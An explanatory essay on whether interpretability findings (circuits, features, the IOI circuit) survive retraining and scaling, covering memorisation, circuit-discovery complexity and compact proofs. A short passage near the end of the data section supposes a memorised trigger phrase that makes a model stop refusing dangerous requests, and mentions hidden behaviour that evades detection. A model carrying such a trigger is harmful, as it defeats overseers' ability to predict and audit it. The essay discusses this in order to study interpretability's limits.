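# Do interpretations of a neural network survive its retraining into larger versions?

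## What it means for an interpretation to survive retraining

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers choose how the calculation is laid out and how the network is trained, and training adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this method by studying the network's internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses.

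An interpretation explains one particular network, which developers soon train further, retrain from scratch, or replace with a larger one. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) quotes Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if findings mostly failed to carry over to other models, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

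### The parts of an explanation

Training sets a network's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes one input. A language model, which predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, applies the same weights to a recipe and a contract, but it computes activations at the word "salt" only when it processes the recipe.

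Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of activations at every position in the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions. One very simple kind, the previous-token head, brings information about each word to the word after it. The rest of the layer transforms the information at each position separately and often retrieves facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

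A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. For example, researchers have found a direction that tracks whether a chat model is about to refuse a request, and pushing the activations along it makes refusal more or less likely. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one such direction does not rule out that the network also represents refusal in other ways.

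A circuit is a part of the network, with its connections, that accounts for one behaviour. The standard example has two attention heads. When a text that has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" reaches "Ada" again, a previous-token head has already marked "Lovelace" as the word that followed "Ada". An induction head in a later layer finds that mark and raises the probability of "Lovelace".

Researchers check a circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and seeing what changes. Overwriting an induction head should disrupt the repetition of "Lovelace" but leave most other predictions unchanged. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. It shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as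 a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active only on words of praise.

These tools can fail after retraining for different reasons. Researchers fit a probe or an SAE to one network's activations, so it may stop working if the retrained network represents the same property along a different direction. An ablation result is about a specific component, and the retrained network may use a different component for the same job.

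### Why a larger network might use another method

A compute-bounded network performs a fixed amount of computation for each output and learned its weights on a finite training budget. A transformer with 32 layers passes every piece of text through all 32, however hard the question. Steps that depend on one another have to happen in order, so the number of layers limits how many the network can perform in a single pass.

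A transformer can work out the result of a long series of steps without using a layer for each step, as Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). Their result applies, for example, to a lamp that is initially off and a list of instructions, each either "press the switch" or "do nothing". Updating the lamp's state after every instruction would take about one layer per instruction, but a single layer can add up the presses and check whether the total is odd. They proved that for any process with a fixed number of states, the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the network can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on. In their experiments, ordinary training found such shortcuts, but they generalised poorly to sequence lengths outside the training data. *The Topological Trouble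 With Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have kept finding similar solutions in models with limited depth.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works out how much extra layers help with two problems. One is recognising a regular language, which is any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, such as the lamp example. The other is deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected.

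| Layers | Longest string their construction covers | Largest graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | about 440,000 symbols | about 2.1 billion points |

At these sizes, weights that solve the problem exactly are known to exist. Training may not find them, although the depth it required in the language-recognition experiments was close to the theoretical one. For an input of 10,000 symbols, an 80-layer model is deep enough for an exact procedure, while a 32-layer model is not guaranteed to be and may learn a rule of thumb instead. Someone who had explained that rule of thumb would have learned little about the larger model.

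The clearest case involves much smaller networks. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot complete the "Ada Lovelace" pattern in general unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can. A one-layer network has to use a cruder method, such as fixed associations between an earlier word, the current word and a likely next one. Induction heads can also replace such a method during a single training run. In the two-layer networks of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers early in training, perhaps through associations of this kind. By the end, the induction heads had taken over this role, and removing the first layer's direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

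None of this shows that large language models switch methods as they grow. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It fitted a linear map between two models with different numbers of layers and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. Models can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, since each written step adds another pass through the layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes this as adding to effective depth. An explanation of one pass through a model that works this way covers only one step of its method.

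### Four kinds of change

"Retraining" can refer to several kinds of change, which affect an old explanation differently. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, which helps distinguish these changes.

A developer can retrain a network with the same architecture and data but a new seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. A developer can also train the existing weights further, for example on medical text or examples of polite refusal, in which case much of the old network may remain. A third option is to keep the existing weights, add layers or width around them, and continue training. A developer can also build a larger model from scratch, with new random weights and often new data.

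The most important distinction is between persistence and recurrence. A finding persists if it still holds after the same weights have been trained further. It recurs if it holds again in a network trained from new random weights, whether that network is the same size or larger. Further training and enlarging a trained network test persistence, and in both cases one can track what happens to a particular attention head. Training from a new seed or training a larger model from scratch tests recurrence. No head in the new network descends from a head in the old one, so anything the networks have in common must come from the task, data, architecture or training method they share.

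Larger models are usually trained from scratch. In Pythia, a family of open models that researchers use for comparisons like these, the 410-million-parameter model was trained separately from the 14-million-parameter one. Most claims that an explanation "scales" are therefore claims about recurrence, meaning that the same circuit appears again in separately trained models. Evidence that a circuit survives fine-tuning does little to support them. Evidence of recurrence also does little to show that a circuit will survive fine-tuning, since a circuit could appear in every fresh run and still break under a particular course of further training.

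Researchers disagree about how much is likely to recur after retraining. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained networks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations also converge. They find the weak version better supported. If only the weak version is true, a description of the algorithm might carry over to the next model even though every probe and SAE had to be fitted again.

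### Five ways for two mechanisms to correspond

Suppose someone reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks what this finding implies about the same model trained with another seed. Taken literally, it implies almost nothing, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and there is no reason for head 1 to have the same function in both models.

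Trott proposes five looser senses in which mechanisms in two networks can be the same. They can perform the same function. They can sit at the same position, either absolute (layer 4) or relative to the network's depth (two thirds of the way up). They can develop at the same time in training. They can stand in the same relation to other components, as an induction head does to its previous-token head. And their weights can form similar configurations. He treats function as the minimum and probably the only strict requirement, and the others as further evidence. Mechanisms can match more closely in one sense than in another, as in his own test on Pythia models, where previous-token heads were far more consistent in when they appeared than in where they appeared.

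An example shows how much the choice matters. Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of the paper's examples. The paper traced this behavior to 26 heads, most of which help carry out three steps: detect which name has occurred twice, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name. The copying is done by "name mover" heads, the most important of which are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the number before the point is the layer, counted from zero.

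A 48-layer model trained from scratch might also complete the sentence correctly. What should it contain if the claim about name movers carries over?

If the interpretation survives at the level of function, the larger model should have name movers somewhere, meaning heads that attend to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. Replacing their activations with their average should weaken the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". A weak effect would not prove that the larger model lacks name movers, because GPT-2 small also has backup heads that start copying the name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

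The heads' position could mean their layer number, in which case they should again be in the tenth and eleventh layers, or their relative depth, in which case they should be at around the fortieth to forty-fourth. Relative depth seems the more natural reading, since copying the answer is the last step of the procedure.

The heads should appear after a similar amount of training text in both models. Checking this requires copies of each model saved partway through training, which developers do not release for most models.

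If the relations between heads survive, the larger model's name movers should depend on other heads that signal which name to avoid, and those heads should depend on heads that detect the repetition. This claim is much stronger than the functional one, because a model could have working name movers but identify the repeated name in some other way.

The prediction about weight space is the hardest to state. A wider model has weight matrices of a different shape, so one can't compare them with the smaller model's entry by entry, but one can compare their properties. Wang and colleagues applied a head's output weights to each name as if the head attended to nothing else, and counted how often the same name came out among the top five candidates. The three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. A similar score in the larger model would be evidence that the two models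 share a configuration, though a coarse one.

So "the IOI circuit carries over" can be true of the circuit's function and false of everything else. Even within a single model, "the IOI circuit" may not refer to one definite circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another. For IOI, all three models tested had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. A failed comparison between a small and a large model might therefore be due to a change of wording rather than size. Requiring an exact match would also be a mistake. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that scaled or adapted models often keep similar algorithms, and that matching them component by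 component is too strict. The correspondence one needs depends on the use. A monitor that reads one head's activations works only if that same head keeps its role, whereas a prediction about how models treat unfamiliar names may require only that the procedure carries over.

### Two connected questions

The IOI circuit is a favourable case in one respect, because it is close to pure code. In an analogy common in this subject, code is a procedure the weights apply to many inputs, and data is particular information they store, such as one person's birthplace. The researchers drew the names at random, so nothing the model has stored about any actual John or Mary helps with the task. Networks hold a great deal of both code and data in the same weights, with no label to distinguish them.

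A network's weights mix code with data, which may make the network very hard to explain. If a full explanation has to include every stored fact, it may be nearly as long as the list of weights. It would also need rewriting with each new version, because new training text brings new facts and a larger model can store more of them. An account of a procedure might hold for many versions, provided that procedures can be separated from facts and the boundary between them does not move. That boundary may well move as networks grow. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure, as opposed to unpredictable content, an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Structure in this sense is not quite the same as code, but the measure's dependence on the observer's limits suggests that a larger network might produce from a rule what a small one can only memorise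 item by item.

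## The argument that stored data makes networks hard to explain

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can summarise what they do. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) took this contrast as a reason to doubt that trained weights have any explanation a person could follow. They were urging neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead of what a mature brain represents, but much of their argument concerns artificial networks.

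### Incompressible knowledge

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it, short enough to pass on to somebody else.
2. Most of the information in a capable network comes from the world, by way of the training data.
3. Much of that information is incompressible. It consists of particulars that do not follow from any shorter set of principles.
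4. A description of the trained network that reproduces its abilities would therefore be too long to count as understanding.
5. The architecture, the learning rule and the objective (the score that training tries to improve) do have compact descriptions, so these are what people can hope to understand.

Balloons are their example of incompressible knowledge. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, and people know similar things about roughly 30,000 categories of object.

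Lillicrap and Kording also compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows how many rules it would take to play Go unbeatably. Lillicrap and Kording think the usefulness of such rules has a heavy tail, meaning that any small set of the best rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. A short account of a strong Go network would then omit much of what makes it strong. The attempts they cite to shrink image classifiers suggest a similar difficulty. Researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 weights, and the shrunken networks were no easier to interpret.

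They qualify the claim about compactness with "at least so far" and allow that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They also wrote that nobody familiar with the methods of 2019 would claim to understand GPT-2 well. Three years later, Wang and colleagues described in three steps how GPT-2 small completes the IOI sentences, so some behaviours have compact accounts. But the argument is mostly about stored facts, and that task barely depends on them.

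If the conclusion is right, the part of a network that people can understand is also the part most likely to stay the same between versions, because a developer can reuse an architecture and a learning rule with new data. But someone who had read only the training code could not tell which method a particular network had learned. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and then generalise differently.

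### Short programs that do not help

Go is a strange example of incompressible knowledge, because everything about good play follows from rules that fit on a page. AlphaZero, a game-playing system built by DeepMind, learned from the rules alone by playing against itself, so almost none of what its weights contain came from the world. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses AlphaZero to show a problem with the usual measures of information. One of these is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. By this measure the weights contain very little information, since a short program could state the rules, run the training with a fixed seed, and output the weights.

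So if "incompressible" has its strict meaning, two of the premises are false of Lillicrap and Kording's main example. It seems fairer to read them as making the weaker claim that Go has no short description that anyone could use with a realistic amount of computation. A program that searches every possible continuation is short and would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search, so their point about Go stands on this reading.

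*From Entropy to Epiplexity* examines the same trade-off between length and speed by training transformers to predict the state of a row of cells after many updates. Each update sets a cell's new state by a simple rule that depends on the cell and its two neighbours. One kind of model predicted the final row directly. With more compute, it learned more and more structure from the data, probably by learning to recognise patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Another kind wrote out the intermediate rows. It did worse with little compute, but above a certain threshold it suddenly did better than the first kind, and the estimated length of the best model dropped sharply. This is probably because it then had enough compute to apply the simple rule over and over.

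In a case like this, the model with more computation has the shorter explanation, and a catalogue of the other model's travelling patterns would not help much in understanding it. According to the paper, such cases are uncommon, and more computation should reveal more structure when the data is natural and the budgets are realistic.

The strict reading is more plausible for language models, because no amount of computation can derive a stranger's birthplace from general principles. But a complicated world does not guarantee an equally complicated network, because how much incompressible material a network contains depends on what it has memorised. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* estimated that over 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images, was random for the models tested. A network can model the images well without storing random details such as exact pixel values.

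### Why memorised facts have no intermediate steps

Lillicrap and Kording worry about the quantity of stored data. After failing to explain fully how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a different reason for pessimism in the fourth post of its 2023 *Fact Finding* series. The team's argument would apply even to a network that had memorised only a few dozen facts.

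Microfeatures and macrofeatures differ in how specific they are. A microfeature, such as "this is Michael Jordan", describes one input, or a few closely related ones, so narrowly that it is of little use for others. A macrofeature, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left" for images, applies to many inputs and could help with new ones. "The first name is George" is also a macrofeature, but it is irrelevant to which sport somebody plays.

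In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples do not help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help much in predicting Donovan Mitchell's team. The input to such a task cannot contain relevant macrofeatures, because a network could use them to generalise. Partway through the lookup, some activations may represent irrelevant macrofeatures, such as the athlete's first name. The rest can only represent arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete, with no phrase that describes the pattern.

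A circuit explanation breaks a computation into steps whose intermediate results mean something. Pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate results, so the team concludes that the only complete circuit explanation of it is the full lookup table.

A table of inputs and outputs can describe any neuron if the set of inputs is finite. For an edge detector, the table would list its output on every image in a collection. But "detects a vertical edge on the left" is much shorter, and it also lets us predict what the neuron will do with images outside the collection. The memorising neuron has no short description of this kind.

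The team allows for other styles of explanation. Perhaps each neuron makes a weak guess and the network adds the guesses up. But whenever the researchers ruled out one hypothesis like this, many similar ones remained. One can also ask why the network gives an answer instead of how, and trace the answer back to particular training examples.

The argument also doesn't rule out a readable lookup. A network could dedicate one neuron to each text it memorises, an idea that a 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls naive. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for building fact-storing layers without retraining, and anyone who follows it knows how the lookup table got into the weights. But there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to store facts in such an orderly way.

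A lot of factual recall is instead what the team calls memorisation with rules of thumb. Adding "s" gives the right English plural most of the time, but one has to memorise "children". Facts can also be correlated, so that storing them together takes less capacity than storing them separately. And a name's cultural origin may give a hint about which sport the person plays. In all these cases it makes sense to look for the macrofeatures behind the rule, while the exceptions remain a lookup table.

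A macrofeature found in one network may not recur in the next. The team notes that small networks trained to classify points on a red and blue checkerboard divide the board differently depending on factors such as the random seed and the number of neurons.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a network has memorised the sports of 1,500 unrelated people, each equally likely to play baseball, basketball or American football. There are 3 to the power of 1,500 possible tables, so singling out the right one takes

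1,500 × log2(3) ≈ 1,500 × 1.585 ≈ 2,377 bits.

That is about 300 bytes, not counting the list of names. No encoding uses fewer bits on average. Storing the sports of ten times as many people takes ten times as many bits, about 23,774. In both cases, the procedure is to find the name and return the sport stored with it.

A rule of thumb reduces the number of bits needed per person. Suppose guessing from the name alone gives the right sport 80% of the time, and the errors are split evenly between the other two sports. Each person then takes about 0.92 bits instead of 1.58, and the table for 1,500 people shrinks to about 1,383 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule. The table still grows in proportion to the number of people.

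Given these numbers, the DeepMind team cannot have failed because there was too much data. The 2.8 billion weights of Pythia 2.8B take up about 45 billion bits at 16 bits each, and 2,377 bits is a negligible fraction of that. The researchers had the whole table of athletes and sports before they started, but they could not work out how the weights implemented it.

Length, incompressibility and difficulty are therefore different properties, and they do not always occur together:

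| Object | Length | Is there a shorter equivalent? | Can people follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed list of 15,000 unrelated people and their sports | Long | No | Yes |
| A program that plays Go by exhaustive search | Short | It hardly needs one | Yes, though no computer could finish running it |
| AlphaZero's weights | Long | Yes, the program that trained them | Only in part |
| The sports of 1,500 people, stored in a network's weights | A short table spread over many weights | Yes, the table | The table, yes; how the weights store it, not so far |

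### Weights as a compiled program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, is more hopeful, and compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering ordinary software. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand the network by checking inputs one at a time. Software presents the same problem, but people can reverse engineer it because a program's code is finite and far smaller than a table of everything the program might do. Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the processor that runs the program. A network may have hundreds of billions of weights, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them eventually.

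This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the number of possible inputs makes understanding hopeless. It does little to address the complaint of Lillicrap and Kording, who already accept that the weights are a complete description but say that having it does not help. Olah himself warns against expecting short explanations and thinks the work will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

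Their disagreement may be about what counts as understanding. The engineers who maintain an operating system each understand parts of it and together understand all of it, though probably none of them could describe the whole. If that is enough for software, Lillicrap and Kording's first premise is too strong, because an explanation can be very long if people can divide it up.

Researchers may not be able to divide up a network in the same way. People wrote the operating system in parts that made sense to them, but training doesn't have to produce such parts. Olah himself says that researchers must be able to split activations into pieces that they can understand independently, as a programmer splits memory into variables. If the DeepMind team is right, a pure lookup has no such pieces between the name and the answer, so the comparison with an operating system fits a network's procedures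 better than its memorised facts.

### Does generalisation imply a shorter description?

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks there is mathematical reason to expect that a network has a description much simpler than its weights. He made this argument in a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability research, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023). He said that neural networks make good predictions about data they have not seen, even when they have more weights than training data points. He argued that a function that fits its training data and keeps working elsewhere must be simple in some sense, with a description shorter than the number of data points. If the weights outnumber the data points, the description must also be shorter than the weights.

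The premise about weights and data points does not fit large language models. GPT-3, which Bushnaq used as an example, has 175 billion weights, but OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is a data point for the model to predict. Developers have since often used 20 or more tokens per weight. When data points outnumber weights, a description can be shorter than the data without being shorter than the weights.

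Bushnaq's other arguments do not depend on the premise. A polynomial with 175 billion adjustable numbers, fitted to internet text, would do terribly on new text because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 does well on new text, so it cannot consist entirely of stored data. He also appealed to singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the weights compute the same function. If the weights can move along a line without worsening the fit, the network effectively has one fewer adjustable number. He believes trained networks are far simpler in this sense than their weight counts suggest.

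*From SLT to AIT* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a formal successor to the argument. It considers an idealised learner that takes into account every possible setting of a network's weights. The learner's total error, measured in bits, is at most the total error of any predictor the network can implement plus the number of bits needed to describe that predictor, up to a small tolerance. The result does not assume that new data resemble the old.

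The bound allows for long descriptions, because a description only needs to be short compared with the data. Suppose the best predictor of text takes 30 billion bits to describe, or almost 4 gigabytes. Spread over 300 billion tokens, that adds at most 0.1 bits of error per token. The theorem also guarantees good prediction when a short enough predictor exists, whereas Bushnaq inferred a short description from good prediction in the debate. The theorem doesn't support that inference, so we can't use it to conclude from a network's good predictions that the network has a short description.

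Real training also differs from the idealised learner. *Proof idea* (2025), an earlier sketch, describes ordinary training as a low-compute approximation of that learner. Goodfire's post does not settle how closely learning with a network resembles a search through short programs. It says the resemblance will probably not hold for some architectures, since its definition of a network is loose enough to include polynomials.

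Segerie called Bushnaq's case "probably one of the best arguments" for the feasibility of interpretability that he had heard. But he objected that even if a short description exists, there is no reason to think humans could understand it. A commenter on the transcript raised a similar worry, giving the hypothetical example of a network with a trillion weights that was only as complex as one with 100 million, which would still be far too complex for anyone to comprehend. So the mathematics gives some reason to expect a shorter description, but not one short enough for people to understand.

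### Understanding a database without reading it

Bushnaq accepted that GPT-3 must store plenty of facts, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but did not think this mattered much. He called the stored facts "just a database", which one can set aside to study how the network determines when to look something up. This is probably the best reply to Lillicrap and Kording, because it grants that the facts are incompressible. The lookup works the same way whether the network stores 2,377 bits about sports or ten times as many.

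The reply works when each record affects only the content of an answer. If someone changes the sport in an athlete's record from baseball to basketball, the network should change its answers about which sport the athlete plays and about anything that depends on it, such as the size of the ball. A researcher can explain how the network arrives at both answers but must read the record to predict them.

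Setting memorised data aside works less well for chess and Go. Segerie suggested that a chess network might have memorised how to play certain endgames, as strong human players do, and that these endgames might have no short description. Treating the memorised positions as a separate database would then leave out part of the skill to be explained. The same is true of Lillicrap and Kording's long tail of Go rules, if each rule applies to many positions.

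The reply fails when a stored item determines which procedure the network uses. Memorising "children" does this on a small scale, because it stops the network from adding "s" to "child". A setting in a configuration file can do the same for an entire program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* lists arbitrary on/off settings, along with randomly generated passwords for software, among the data with almost no structure to learn. Yet one such setting, a single bit, may determine whether a program encrypts its files. An item that contains almost no information can therefore change a lot of behaviour.

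A language model could similarly have memorised one phrase that makes it stop refusing dangerous requests. A researcher might correctly explain how the model stores phrases, how it recognises them and how it normally refuses, and still be wrong about what it will do when a user types that phrase. The phrase is only a few words long, but knowing how the lookup works doesn't reveal where it is stored among millions of other records.

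## What computational complexity and proofs say about explaining a network

Testing is very unlikely to find a single phrase that a network has memorised. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^10, or about 10^47, different inputs of ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^21 years to try them all.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a better method. It implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether that program ever prints a given word. But the proof depends on programs that may run forever, because no algorithm can always distinguish a program that will never stop from one that has not stopped yet. A compute-bounded network does a fixed amount of computation per output, so it always finishes if its inputs and outputs have a maximum length. It then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a computer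 could in principle answer any question about its outputs by trying them all. In practice, it matters how much of this search one can skip by using the weights.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and has to determine whether they differ. It has four neurons. Neuron 1 computes a − b, neuron 2 computes b − a, neuron 3 computes a + b, and neuron 4 computes a + b − 1. Each neuron outputs its result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network adds the outputs of neurons 1, 2 and 3, halves the sum, subtracts the output of neuron 4, and answers "different" if the final score is above 0.25.

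| a, b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 alone give the right answer to all four inputs, and so do neurons 3 and 4 alone. Each pair is a sufficient circuit, meaning a set of neurons that reproduces the network's answers without the rest of the network. Each pair is also minimal, because it stops working if it loses either neuron. Six of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four neurons are sufficient circuits.

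Checking 15 sets is easy, but a network with 100 neurons has about 10^30 sets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any algorithm can avoid such a search. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of successive layers of neurons like the ones above and make up a large part of every transformer. They treated an algorithm as feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A problem is NP-hard if a feasible algorithm for it would also give feasible algorithms for thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and logic. Nobody has found a feasible algorithm for any of those problems in half a century.

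| Task | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-hard | Harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose activations, copied from one input, make the network give that input's output on others | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
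| Find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Feasible | Open |
| Find a sufficient circuit, possibly with surplus neurons, and one neuron it cannot do without | Feasible | Open |

The problem in the top row is harder when the circuit must work for every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then hard. For a few known inputs, one can run the circuit and compare its output with the network's.

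For the four hard tasks in the table, no feasible algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or one arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. This is true even if the algorithm is allowed to be wrong occasionally. These results assume, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no feasible algorithms. The tasks remain hard even when the network has few layers.

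The last task in the table is feasible because it requires less. It can be done by removing neurons one at a time until the answers change. In the example, removing neuron 3 changes nothing, and removing neuron 1 next breaks the network. Neurons 1, 2 and 4 are therefore a sufficient circuit that needs neuron 1 but not neuron 4. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method from 2023 also removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect. They think this explains why such methods find useful circuits that often contain surplus parts and often fail on inputs outside the test set.

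### What the worst case implies for trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The usual proof translates a known hard problem into a network, so that finding the circuit would also solve the original problem. So there are some networks in which no feasible algorithm can find the circuit, but ordinary training may never produce one of them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can also hide a behaviour in certain networks so that no feasible procedure detects it, but this result doesn't show what training usually produces either.

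Many problems that are hard in the worst case are manageable in practice. Satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, is NP-hard, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several of their tasks translate efficiently into satisfiability problems if the inputs are known, so existing solvers might help.

They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because current search methods often return unfaithful circuits, or different circuits depending on the settings. This evidence seems fairly weak, because a poor search method would have the same trouble with a network with plenty of structure. Researchers have also found circuits without solving the hard version of the problem. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10^43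 possible subsets, but researchers found the 26-head IOI circuit by following effects back from the output, and they did not have to prove that no smaller circuit would work.

The difference between finding and checking matters for retraining. After further training, a researcher can check the old circuit with little computation by running it in the new network and comparing the answers on known inputs. If the network is instead trained from scratch, the researcher has no list of neurons to check and must start the search again.

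### Several correct interpretations of one network

The four-neuron network's method can be described in more than one way. One description is that neurons 1 and 2 check whether either number is on without the other. Another is that neurons 3 and 4 count how many numbers are on and cancel the result if the count is two. Neurons 3 and 4 can also be described as checking whether at least one number is on, but not both, which gives the same answers as counting.

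Ablating neurons one at a time makes the choice look easier than it is. Removing neuron 4 causes a wrong answer to the input 1, 1, whereas removing any other single neuron changes nothing. Someone who tried only this would conclude that neuron 4 is essential and that the network works by counting. Yet the network still gives four right answers when neurons 3 and 4 are removed together.

The network's interpretation is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. I designed this network to be ambiguous, but exhaustive searches of very small networks have found four kinds of ambiguity. Several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour, and several descriptions can fit the same circuit. Several algorithms can also pass a strict causal test, in which researchers swap internal values between inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.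 Finally, a single algorithm can match different parts of the same network equally well.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to predict or control the network, two explanations that do this equally well can both be acceptable. If the aim is to know how the network really works, researchers need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that agree. They cannot count on every network having a single correct interpretation.

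Ambiguity also complicates comparisons between an old network and its replacement. Even if both networks contain both circuits, a search might return neurons 1 and 2 in one and the counting circuit in the other, making it look as though retraining had changed the method. Further training could also reduce the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 to zero without changing any answers, so tests of the network's behaviour would not reveal that one of the explanations had become false. A good comparison therefore has to test for each algorithm in both networks.

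### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and a different seed, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to try them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

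The researchers worked out the method on one network, then confirmed it on the other 150. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, and copies what it attends to. If the input contains 50 and 49, the head attends mostly to 50.

The longest proof uses none of this and runs the network on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. The proof can then show that the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers. For the input [50, 7, 30, 12], these include [50, 7, 7, 12] and [50, 30, 30, 12]. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power.

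The shortest proofs also use the explanation of how attention works. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, one can group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. In general, wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to use the value that would hurt accuracy most.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
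|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. But Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation leaves out something important.

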